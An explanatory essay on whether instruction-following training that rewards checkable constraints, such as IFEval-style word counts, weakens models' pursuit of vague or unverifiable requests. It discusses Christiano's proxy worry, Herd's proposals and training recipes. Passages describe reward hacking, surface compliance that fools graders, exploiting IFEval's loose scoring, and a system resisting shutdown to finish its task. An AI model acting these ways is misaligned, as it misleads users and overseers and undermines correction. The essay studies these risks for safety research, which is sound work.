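# Instruction-following as a trained and graded skill: does rewarding checkable obedience weaken the pursuit of vague instructions?

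## How models are trained to follow instructions, and the decoupling argument

Instruction-following is an AI system's ability to carry out a request made in ordinary language. In chatbots and coding agents, it is most of what users mean when they say the system works. Developers have to train this ability into the system, which requires a person or a program to grade how well an answer carried out the request. Checking whether an answer is under 200 words is easy, but judging whether its advice was any good is very hard.

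The difference matters for a debate in AI safety. Some researchers worry that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. A natural reply is that an instruction-following system avoids this problem, since its user can tell it to pursue something that nobody can measure. The strength of that reply depends on what the system learned in training.

### From text predictor to assistant

A large language model starts out as a text predictor. Developers give it a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that, given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model has learned a lot about text but has no particular tendency to help anyone. If a user types "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler", the base model may write the letter, or it may write the next line of a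 forum thread about bad landlords, because that is also a plausible continuation.

Instruction tuning is any training that turns this predictor into a model that does what people ask. Its simplest form is imitation. People write requests and good answers to them, or a stronger model writes the answers, and developers continue the same next-token training on those pairs. The model still predicts text, but the text is now always a request followed by a competent attempt at it. Imitation is limited because somebody has to produce the good answers first.

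Comparing two answers is usually cheaper than writing one. So in a further stage the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. Raters cannot judge every answer in a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

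P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two letters have equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the simplest version of this set-up, raters record only their choice, not their reason. If a rater picked a letter that was both shorter and more polite, that record alone gives the reward model no information about which quality led to the choice.

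Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so the quantity they maximise is roughly

average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

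where β sets the price of drift. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model only approximates the raters, and the raters only approximate what the user needed. Under enough pressure the model finds answers that raise the score without achieving what the score stands for, which researchers call reward hacking.

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that computes the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run tests on code, or count words, and it typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its scores aren't affected by fatigue or flattery, and it costs very little per answer, but it can reward only what someone has managed to write as a check.

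### Hard, soft, vague and unverifiable

Suppose the person with the broken boiler spells out the request. The letter should be under 150 words, include the date 3 March, be polite, and get the landlord to fix the boiler this week.

The word limit and the date are hard constraints, which are requirements that code can check. Politeness is a soft constraint, a stated requirement that takes judgement to check, though two raters will usually agree on whether a letter is rude. The last requirement, that the boiler work again, is an unverifiable instruction, one whose fulfilment the grader cannot reliably check even though its meaning may be perfectly clear. A grader during training sees only the letter, not how the landlord responds to it.

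A vague instruction, by contrast, leaves open what would count as success. In "Make this letter better," for example, "better" could mean warmer, more threatening, or just free of spelling mistakes, and the user may not have decided which.

An instruction can be vague or unverifiable without being both. "Tell me something funny" is very vague, yet the person who asked knows within seconds whether it worked. "List every clause in this lease that could cost me money" is fairly precise, but a rater with ten minutes and no legal training cannot tell a complete list from one that omits the worst clause. A property lawyer with a free afternoon could. Verifiability therefore depends on the grader and on how much the developer will spend on grading, as well as on the instruction, whereas a better grader does not make an instruction less vague. A developer can scrutinize one finished model far more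 closely than each answer in a training run, so some of what goes unchecked in training gets checked later.

### Christiano's worry about measurable goals

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated the concern behind this debate in a well-known 2019 forum post, *What failure looks like*. Its first part starts with the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that lead to the vote. Both techniques work for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the society he hopes for, has no such measure to guide the search, so they have to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well.

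Christiano lists other similar pairs: lowering reported crime against preventing crime, raising a person's reported life satisfaction against helping them live a good life, and making someone richer on paper against giving them more effective control over resources. The first goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. He claims that machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search vast spaces of possible actions. He also claims that institutions which already favour measurable goals will favour them more.

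For a while people cope. They notice that a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and add restrictions by hand. In Christiano's story this repair work eventually becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning and comes to rely on trial and error as well, aimed at some measurable target of its own. Law enforcement ends up producing a feeling of security partly by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. There may never be a moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. (The second part of the post concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is a separate problem.)

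Christiano thinks such a system probably would not do anything conspicuously terrible early on. In the comments he imagines a system that takes whatever actions it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He expects that a straightforward version of this could avoid killing anyone, and that the videos would still look fine by the time things had gone badly wrong. To see the fault, raters would have to grasp facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension, so they could grade conscientiously and still grade the wrong thing. In the same thread, however, Christiano says his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

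Tobias Baumann raised the objection that leads to the decoupling argument, also in the comments on Christiano's post. He pointed out that human organisations chase measurable targets too, and asked why AI should make matters worse. If present systems cannot optimise for things that are hard to measure, this seemed to him a limitation of current methods, which a generally intelligent system ought to overcome. Christiano agreed that AI need not have a comparative advantage in easy-to-measure goals, but said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works. He added that getting past the problem would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

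### The argument in steps

Baumann's objection leaves open how a system would come to pursue a goal that its trainers could not measure. Instruction-following is one possible mechanism. Parts of the argument for it are scattered across forum discussions, and the version below is a reconstruction that lets readers assess each premise separately.

1. Training on a wide range of requests gives a model a general disposition to follow instructions.
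2. In use, the instruction supplies the goal.
3. An instruction can name a goal that nobody can measure.
4. So the goal that the model pursues in use need not be anything that its developers measured in training.

Step 3 is hard to deny, since anyone can type "help me work out which candidate would be better for the country". The conclusion is also fairly modest. It concerns what the model pursues, not how well it succeeds, so a model could sincerely try to prevent crime and be bad at it.

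The argument depends mostly on step 1, and there is a decent case for it. If a system is trained only to lower reported crime, nothing in the data separates preventing crime from discouraging people from reporting it, so there is little reason to expect the system to learn the first. When a model is instead trained on many thousands of unrelated requests, such as letters, proofs, recipes and bug fixes, the measure of success changes from one request to the next, but every good answer fits its request. That variety might specify "do what the instruction says" far better than any amount of crime data could specify "prevent crime". The instruction is also always in the text the model reads, whereas in ordinary training the reward never is. A disposition tied to the instruction therefore seems more natural to learn than one tied to the reward, at least early on.

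Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because the model has to turn the instruction's words into a goal using what it has learned about those words. If raters rewarded confident, well-organised advice as "helpful", a user who asks for helpful advice may get what the raters considered helpful.

A lot of safety thinking relies on something like step 1. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the goal roughly as building AI systems that follow our instructions in safe ways, and argues that this tolerates much more error than building systems whose long-term aims we would be happy to see optimised to the extreme. *Giving AIs safe motivations* proposes that developers first ensure AIs follow instructions on inputs where a mistake would be survivable, then work on extending that behaviour to dangerous inputs. It identifies scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI work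 that people could not judge unaided, as a key open question for the first stage.

### Herd's qualified case for instruction-following

Of these works, Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* is the fullest sympathetic discussion of instruction-following. Herd considers a developer who says that its first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason and learn about any topic, will be safe because "it will do what we tell it to". He thinks developers are more likely to take this route than to train for human values directly, and that it is probably also easier, though not as easy as he once believed.

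Herd's reasons are largely practical. A model that often ignored its users would probably never reach the market, so developers already have a commercial incentive to make models follow instructions. He says that current models rarely disobey, though he gives no figures and adds that even one failure in a thousand is intuitively far too many for safety. Instruction-following also leaves room to correct mistakes, which a fixed set of values does not, because the person in charge can explain further and the system can ask questions. That person can tell the system to predict the results of a major request and check before acting, or to be honest about its intentions, which would help them correct it.

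The first of four problems is that current training rewards fulfilling the last instruction. A capable system whose top priority is fetching the coffee has a reason to resist both shutdown and new instructions, because either would leave the coffee unfetched. Herd's best fix is to have the system prioritize the next instruction over the current one, but a system that prioritizes future instructions has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. He therefore adds a standing instruction to shut down on request, which takes priority over both, and admits that the whole arrangement feels like a clumsy hack.

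The second problem is deciding whose instructions count and stopping the model from obeying anyone else. Herd worries that stronger training in obedience could also make a model more obedient to intruders who use jailbreaks, prompts that get it to ignore its restrictions. The third is that people will give foolish or malicious instructions, which matters because the decoupling argument, if it works, applies to bad goals too. This danger grows with the number of people who control such systems.

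The fourth comes closest to the present question. Herd counts roughly four objectives that developers train current models towards: predicting the dataset, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. He worries about the last because developers optimise reasoning models fairly strongly for correct answers, a target not closely tied to human interests. If a system also has a memory, it can reason about how its goals fit together and keep its conclusions, which makes the resulting mix of goals hard to predict. He still thinks instruction-following is perhaps the best realistic option, mainly as an interim step that is good enough to get the system's help with the harder job of aligning AI to human values.

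A reader of Herd's post objected that instruction-following may be as hard to achieve as value alignment. We want a system to do what we mean, and perfectly understanding what someone means would require perfectly understanding their values. Herd accepted that there is a continuum and that instruction-following avoids the value problem only partly and temporarily. Another commenter gave the example of a smoker who keeps trying to quit. Either the smoking or the quitting could be read as the mistake, and no policy satisfies every reading of what the smoker wants. Asking the smoker may not resolve this vagueness.

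All four problems arise even if the training works. Herd says he mostly leaves aside technical failures in which instruction-following does not become the system's strongest goal. When a critic complained that these were the main difficulties, he replied that he had set them aside on purpose. So his case, like the decoupling argument, more or less assumes step 1.

The conclusion holds only if training instills a disposition to follow instructions that is about as strong where graders cannot check the result as where they can. This is a stronger claim than the wording of step 1 suggests, and it is the premise in dispute. Good scores in training do not establish it. When the grader can check a request fully, a model that does what the instruction asks and a model that does whatever the grader will score highly give much the same answer, and both get the reward. On the lease with the hidden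 clause, their answers may differ, and a tidy, confident, incomplete list can score as well as a complete one, or better.

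## Why grading the checkable part could weaken the rest

An employer who pays for the parts of a job that are easy to measure may likewise get less of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents thought they would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and that a fixed salary would do less harm.

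### The multitask model

In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school values both but can measure only basic skills, so it pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each measured unit. The teacher puts more effort into basic skills until α only just makes up for the burden of another unit, and more into thinking skills until another unit would be a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches some thinking skills. Without that assumption, the teacher would put no effort into thinking skills even before the bonus, so the bonus could not reduce it.

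The effect of the bonus on t₂ depends on how the two efforts interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definitions: tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. As an illustration, take a teacher who would put one unit of effort into each task without a bonus. Moving x units away from that level on basic skills and y units on thinking skills costs them ½x² + ½y² + kxy, where k is the interaction. With a bonus of 0.3, the teacher chooses:

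| Interaction | Basic skills | Thinking skills |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The bonus raises effort on basic skills every time, but it reduces effort on thinking skills only when the tasks are substitutes.

Leaving aside the teacher's dislike of risk, the best bonus for the school is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

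where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each effort, C₁₂ is the interaction (k above), and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of teaching thinking skills rises (1 above). If both values are 1, the best bonus is 0.5 for the substitutes in the table and 1.5 for the complements. If both efforts come out of a single pool of attention and the school needs some of each, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure: a builder rushing for the bonus would skimp on courtesy and attention to detail.

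### What carries over to gradient training

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies this reasoning to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but has trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. The car may therefore drive better overall if designers reward speed less strongly than they could. But the paper notes that workers have their own aims and need a reason to serve their employer's, whereas an AI system in principle starts with whatever goal its designer sets.

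A model in training receives no wage. The reward determines how its parameters change, so the teacher's risk aversion and private cost of effort have no direct counterpart. The interaction between tasks does have one. Gradient training repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that raises the reward, R, fastest. If U is usefulness on vague requests, a step of size η changes it by approximately

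η × (∇R · ∇U)

The dot product is positive when changes that raise R also raise U, so the two behave like complements, and negative when those changes lower U. Gradient training does not by itself determine the sign. Learning to read requests more carefully should help a model satisfy both the constraints and the purpose of a request, but learning to work a required keyword into every paragraph may help with the constraints and hurt the purpose.

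Checkable constraints and vague requests sometimes compete directly for space in a response. In a 150-word letter, a sentence added only to satisfy a constraint leaves less room to explain the problem with the boiler. The two also compete for a limited number of training examples, although using more of them for constraints should by itself slow progress on vague requests rather than reverse it.

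The problem is also worse for AI because training changes the same parameters that a model's existing tendency to be useful depends on, whereas a school's bonus doesn't change how much the teacher enjoys teaching. The model's tendency can weaken even when there is no shortage of effort, because the reward does nothing to preserve it.

Two formal results seem to show that grading some qualities weakens the others. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim that any optimised AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation misses. In their model, the system divides a fixed amount of effort between qualities. It acts as though a graded quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an ungraded one had weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the user's weight, r is the grader's, and λ is how far grading drives behaviour. Suppose there are two qualities,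 one graded and one ungraded, w is 1 for both, r is 1 for the graded one, λ is 0.5, and quality is the square root of effort. The user would want an even split, but the system puts 80% of its effort into the graded quality.

This shortfall is relative to an ideal, so the model could still have improved. If it began by splitting one unit of effort evenly and training tripled its budget, a 20% share would be 0.6 units, up from 0.5. Wang and Huang also accept that effort on graded qualities can benefit ungraded ones when the two are correlated. Their argument that a single overall score must lose control of almost every quality is less convincing, because a score equal to the user's own valuation is also a single number, and maximising it would cause no distortion.

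*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that keeps optimising a score that leaves out some of what the user cares about, when everything the user cares about draws on limited resources. The paper proves that if the process settles anywhere, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum, because until then the system can always trade a little more of them for something the score counts. Its example is a recommender system with four valued attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. If all four are equal, each is 5 and the total is 20. If the system optimises only two of them and the others fall to zero, the total is about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total rises at first and then falls.

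The initial rise matters because the trade-off is forced only at the limit of what is feasible, and a model partway through training is probably a long way from that limit. It could improve at both following constraints and being useful for some time, and developers stop training long before anything has run to infinity.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a developer is choosing between three policies, where a policy is a model's overall way of answering. The user values the mean of constraint satisfaction and usefulness. A judge, either a person or another model, tries to estimate that mean.

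| Policy | Constraint satisfaction | Usefulness | Value to user | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.825 |

If the current model is A and the reward covers only constraints, moving to B raises the reward even though it leaves the user slightly worse off. C would be better for the user than either, but it gets the same reward as B.

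Adding an accurate measure of usefulness fixes this, because giving it any weight puts C above B. Putting A above B as well requires constraints to carry less than about 57% of the weight. The judge in the table is accurate about A and C but rates B's usefulness at 0.80 instead of 0.50, perhaps because B's answers are tidy and confident. This error puts B first, so the reward now favours B over the more useful C, whereas a reward for constraints alone didn't distinguish between them.

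### How the starting model can break the tie

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the RLHF formula above, in which β is the price of drifting from the starting model. The probability it gives to an answer y is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model and R(y) is the reward. If two answers have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them stay where they were. This favours C if the starting model already writes useful answers more often than useless ones that meet the constraints. That is plausible, because the starting model has usually been through instruction tuning by imitation. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, it encodes fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable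 responses.

To see how much this helps, suppose A, B and C are three styles of answer to one request, the starting model uses A 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%, and β is 0.05. If the reward covers only constraints, B and C each score 0.15 higher than A, which multiplies their odds against A by about 20. The optimal policy then uses A 31% of the time, C 62% and B 7%. Average constraint satisfaction rises from 0.815 to about 0.904, and the user gains overall. Average usefulness still falls slightly, from 0.698 to 0.686, because the reward amplifies the rare bad answers along with the good ones.

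If the starting model instead favoured B over C by nine to one, usefulness would fall from 0.682 to about 0.576, and the user would be worse off overall. How well the tie-break works depends on the starting model's preferences, and it can't produce an answer to which that model gave zero probability.

C's advantage is harder to preserve when the judge is biased. The judge scores B 0.05 higher than C, which cuts C's original nine-to-one advantage to about 3.3 to one when β is 0.05. If the developer lowers β to 0.02 to get more reward, B becomes more common than C.

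Some developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for reasoning models, omits it on the grounds that such models need to move far from where they started. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists several other recipes that omit the penalty and two that keep it and report substantial gains, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. It also describes an experiment by Skywork-OR1's developers in which the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its mathematics score nearly stopped improving.

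*Scaling Up RL* (2025) takes a middle course. It keeps the penalty for stability but periodically resets the reference model. In the idealised formula, each reset applies the multiplier again. Responses with exactly tied scores keep their original odds relative to each other, but a judge's mistake compounds. Two full rounds have the same effect as one round with half the β.

Even without an explicit penalty, reinforcement learning may stay close to the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this follows from training on the model's own answers. If a model generates many answers and is trained only on those that pass a check, those answers keep their original proportions, so if C-style answers outnumbered B-style ones before, they still do. For rewards of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, a standard form of reinforcement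 learning converges to the fully successful policy nearest to where it began.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no drift penalty. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while imitation training that reached similar performance on the new task reduced them substantially. One of those benchmarks, IFEval, tests instructions that code can check, and the rest also have set answers or automatic tests. The experiment supports the idea that unrewarded abilities persist, but it provides little evidence about whether the model remained useful on vague requests. The researchers say that the effect at frontier scale is unknown.

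*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) points the other way. It studies the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, this text can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. This is consistent with *RL's Razor*, because one theorem concerns what the reward permits and the other concerns which solution training tends to find. But Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest a limit to the tie-break, because they found language drift when models could not solve the task with behaviour they already had. If usefulness behaves like the chain of thought, which is only an analogy, the starting model offers less protection when the reward requires new behaviour.

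Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach. The theorem doesn't show how much reward a developer would give up in practice, but a developer who wants the last few points of reward has a reason to loosen the cap.

### Three ways it could go wrong

"Weakening" the pursuit of vague instructions could mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

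The mildest possibility is that the model gets less practice with vague instructions. It still gets better at them, but more slowly than at checkable ones, because most of the training signal concerns checkable instructions. It should do no worse than its starting model, and fall behind only a comparable model that had more training on vague instructions. This resembles the independent case in the teacher example, with the added fact that practice builds skill.

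Displacement, the move from A to B, means the model gets worse at vague instructions than it was before. It requires either that checkable constraints conflict with vague instructions or that the model's initial tendency to pursue the vague ones wears away. If conflict is the cause, the losses should grow with the weight on constraints and be largest where the constraints are tightest.

With surface compliance, answers look as though they follow the instruction but don't. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students the answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating. The scores could rise without her teaching either basic skills or thinking skills, so she wasn't shifting effort from thinking skills to basic ones. In the three-policy example, the judge who overrates B rewards something similar.

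The predictions differ most clearly if someone grades vague requests twice, once with the grader used in training and once much more carefully:

| Hypothesis | Training grader's score | Careful grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Rises slowly or stays level | Rises slowly or stays level |
| Displacement | Falls, if the grader can see the loss | Falls |
| Surface compliance | Rises | Stays level or falls |

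More than one of these can be true of the same model. Constraint training might make short letters less useful and produce surface compliance in legal advice, where mistakes are harder to spot. More practice on vague requests would help with the mildest problem, but if the grader is easy to fool, more training with that grader makes surface compliance worse.

All three could also be wrong, because the skills might be complements. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models, describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose reward for checkable instructions rose during training alongside two scores for general quality, as would happen if the skills were complements. However, the developers were rewarding all of these scores, so the curves would look the same if the model had learned only surface compliance on the general-quality part.

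### The simplicity defence

The best reply to these worries is that a tendency to follow all kinds of instructions may be the simplest one that fits the training data, given what the model learned in pretraining.

Before instruction tuning, a language model has trained on many requests and responses, and on people's complaints about helpers who obeyed the letter of a request and missed the point. It can already represent what someone wants from a letter to a landlord. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrasted a person paid to move boxes, who understands without being told that they shouldn't knock over a vase in the way, with a robot rewarded only for moving boxes. A language model is arguably closer to the person. Pretraining has taught it a lot about the expectations people leave unsaid, so it doesn't have to learn each one from a reward.

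Training then has to select a behaviour more than build one, and the variety of requests described earlier favours a short rule, "do what the request asks". The rule "do what the request asks where the grader can check, and otherwise do what looks good" has an extra condition, which requires the model to work out what each grader can see. On fully checkable requests, working that out would earn no extra reward. Many imitation examples also come from people who were honestly trying to help, including on vague requests. If gradient training favours simple solutions close to the starting model, it should produce a model that follows the general rule even where nobody was checking.

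On this view, constraint training could even help, because a model that learns to notice every stated requirement is practising close reading, which vague requests need too. The view also allows that a model may get less practice with vague requests and handle them less well, even if it tries equally hard at everything. But it predicts that displacement and surface compliance will be rare or shallow, and tests on unfamiliar kinds of instruction can partly check this prediction.

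One weakness is that a rule's length in English is a poor guide to how simple it is for a network to learn. A network may be able to comply on the surface without a theory of what the grader can see, through a general habit of writing long, confident, well-organised answers. That habit could be simpler than working out what each user needs, and it would fit much of the training data, since good answers are often confident and well organised.

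The other weakness is that simplicity reliably decides between two goals only when the grades fit both equally well, and a biased grader's grades fit pleasing the grader better. Suppose we treat training as a kind of Bayesian updating, with starting odds of a thousand to one in favour of general instruction-following over pleasing the grader. If each comparison shifts the odds by just 1% towards pleasing the grader, they will be even after about 700 comparisons. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, so the defence can survive a lot of careless grading, but not a small, consistent preference for answers like B's.

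## What training recipes and raters reward

Whether real graders favour answers like B's depends on what developers ask them to judge and which requests they are given. Some developers have published both. Their documents show what was rewarded but not what the model learned, because the starting model's habits may still lead it to give the useful answer even when the reward doesn't favour it.

### What InstructGPT's labellers judged

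OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it from the text predictor GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to about 33,000. A reward model trained on the rankings then scored InstructGPT's answers to about 31,000 customer prompts during reinforcement learning.

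When labelling training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order for the final evaluations. In their guidelines for those evaluations, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps solve the task, for example by answering the question a person meant to ask, even if they asked it badly, and by not rambling. In borderline cases, labellers were told to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. As written, the guidelines are about judging usefulness and contain little about formatting.

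Labellers also gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the wrong task, made things up, or satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction. But the reward model learned only from the rankings, so a missed word limit lowered the reward only if it affected how labellers ranked the answer. Labellers judged that InstructGPT still followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did and attempted the wrong task less often, so a general preference signal improved both without a separate reward for constraints.

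Labellers marked only about 26% of the reward model's training prompts as containing an explicit constraint, not counting safety constraints, and about 8% as ambiguous. More than half of the customer prompts asked for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

The weak point was that labellers had to infer what customers wanted from prompts they hadn't written themselves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that users may have intended something different. Labellers also skipped inputs where the task was very unclear, which is sensible if the aim is clean data but kept some of the vaguest requests out of training.

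At one stage, labellers also judged whether an answer was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They instead asked about things a labeller could see in the text, such as violent or sexual content. This is a small example of the substitution Christiano worried about, although they made it openly and in their evaluation criteria rather than in the reward.

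Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices nearly as well, with 72% accuracy for labellers whose rankings it had learned from and 70% for others. The simplicity defence can still hold with that much disagreement if the errors are random, but agreement rates can't reveal errors that labellers share. For example, two labellers will agree if they both mistake a tidy list of lease clauses for a complete one. The screening process tested how candidates handled sensitive content and whether their rankings matched the researchers', but not their legal or technical knowledge.

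Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0, which consist largely of standard language tasks that automatic metrics can score, such as classification, with instructions attached. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of a GPT-3 trained on the contractors' roughly 13,000 examples only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. One explanation the researchers give is that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Training on many easily scored tasks worked less well than training on far fewer tasks like those people actually bring, though the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the same team of contractors wrote the examples and judged the results.

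### How IFEval checks an instruction

Human rating is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, so Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested only instructions that a simple program can check. For their benchmark, IFEval, they chose 25 kinds of instruction that they thought were easy to verify or common in real use, and built 541 prompts from them. They give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction whose standard is too unclear for a program to check.

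| What the program checks | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Use a given word at least 10 times |
| Length | Answer in at most 150 words |
| Format | Include exactly three bullet points |
| Case | Write everything in capital letters |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |
| Language | Answer entirely in Kannada |
| Added content | Add a postscript starting with "P.S." |
| Ending | Finish with an exact phrase |

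One prompt asks what happened when the Tang dynasty ruled China, and requires the answer to use the word "war" at least 8 times and "peace" at least 10 times. A program can pass or fail the answer by counting those two words, without any information about the Tang dynasty.

So an answer that repeated "war" eight times and then "peace" ten times would pass, and an excellent short history that used "war" seven times would fail. The first answer is invented, and a trained model is unlikely to write anything so crude, because the model it started from would almost never have written it. A more realistic problem is a decent history with "peace" forced into several sentences that don't need it.

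Many of the prompts combine a purpose that nobody scores with a detail that the program checks. One asks for a professional email requesting a raise, with a postscript beginning "P.P.S". The program can easily verify the postscript, but not whether the email would persuade a boss. Another asks for a cover letter that uses "the" no more than once, which probably makes the letter worse. Zhou and colleagues also print a response to a request for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone. The response suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and says it is easy to remember because it is alliterative, although it rhymes rather than alliterates. The response still passes the checks, which the mistake doesn't affect.

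Even these checks can reject an answer that follows the instruction. If the instruction is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues added a loose score, which tries eight versions of the answer, including ones without bold markers or without the first or last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. They note that this also lets some wrong answers pass. For example, an answer that exceeds its word limit may fall within it once the first line is removed.

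That causes occasional scoring errors in a test, but a model trained on the loose score could exploit it by putting surplus words in the first line. Zhou and colleagues proposed IFEval as a test of verifiable instructions, and it is sensible for that purpose. Problems could arise if developers treat following such instructions as the whole skill of instruction-following.

### From a test to a reward

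Developers soon used IFEval's constraints to train models. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, defines precise instruction following as the ability to follow verifiable instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A model that wrote three paragraphs on the wrong subject would still count as following that instruction precisely.

The developers wrote 33 examples, one or two for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate more from the perspectives of different imagined people. This produced 29,980 instructions with answers for the model to imitate. They also attached IFEval-style constraints to ordinary instructions from an earlier dataset, giving 65,530 prompts for later stages.

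Constraints take up more of the data as training goes on. They account for about 3% of the prompts for imitation, but about 20% of those for the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. General requests, including real conversations with chatbots, account for about 37% of the preference prompts. (These are shares of the available prompts, and the developers did not use every prompt for both model sizes.)

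The final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares answers to open-ended requests, rose from 33.5% to 34.5%. The 70-billion-parameter model made smaller gains on both. Neither model got worse at open-ended requests by this measure, but this is weak evidence that rewarding constraints does no harm, because the changes are small and the stage also rewarded correct mathematics.

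In *Rufus-Air*, a more recent recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open base model in eight stages. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for any given token. One stage trains instruction-following, and 14,000 single-turn prompts make up about half of its data. To make these prompts, Chang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, generate combinations of two to six constraints and write a short Python function to check each constraint. They then attached the combinations to existing user queries. In their example, the response must have exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" exactly once.

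A response earns a reward only if it satisfies every constraint. By this description, the reward does not depend on whether the response answers the original query. If the user had asked why their boiler keeps losing pressure, three short paragraphs about choosing curtains, with one "therefore", would earn as much as a correct diagnosis. As with the Tang dynasty answer, this is unlikely because the starting model has already trained on about nine million examples, including a great deal of ordinary conversation. But subtler failures, such as a diagnosis that omits the most likely cause to fit the 40-word limit, would not lower the reward either.

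The rest of the stage includes 13,000 conversations, averaging about six turns, in which a model playing the user adds instructions, revises earlier ones and introduces distractions. Code checks what it can in the final response, and a model judge checks the rest. For example, the judge might check that a response doesn't recommend shellfish to someone who mentioned an allergy in the first turn. Remembering the allergy is much closer to serving the user than counting paragraphs is, and including such checks suggests that Amazon's developers see instruction-following as more than formatting.

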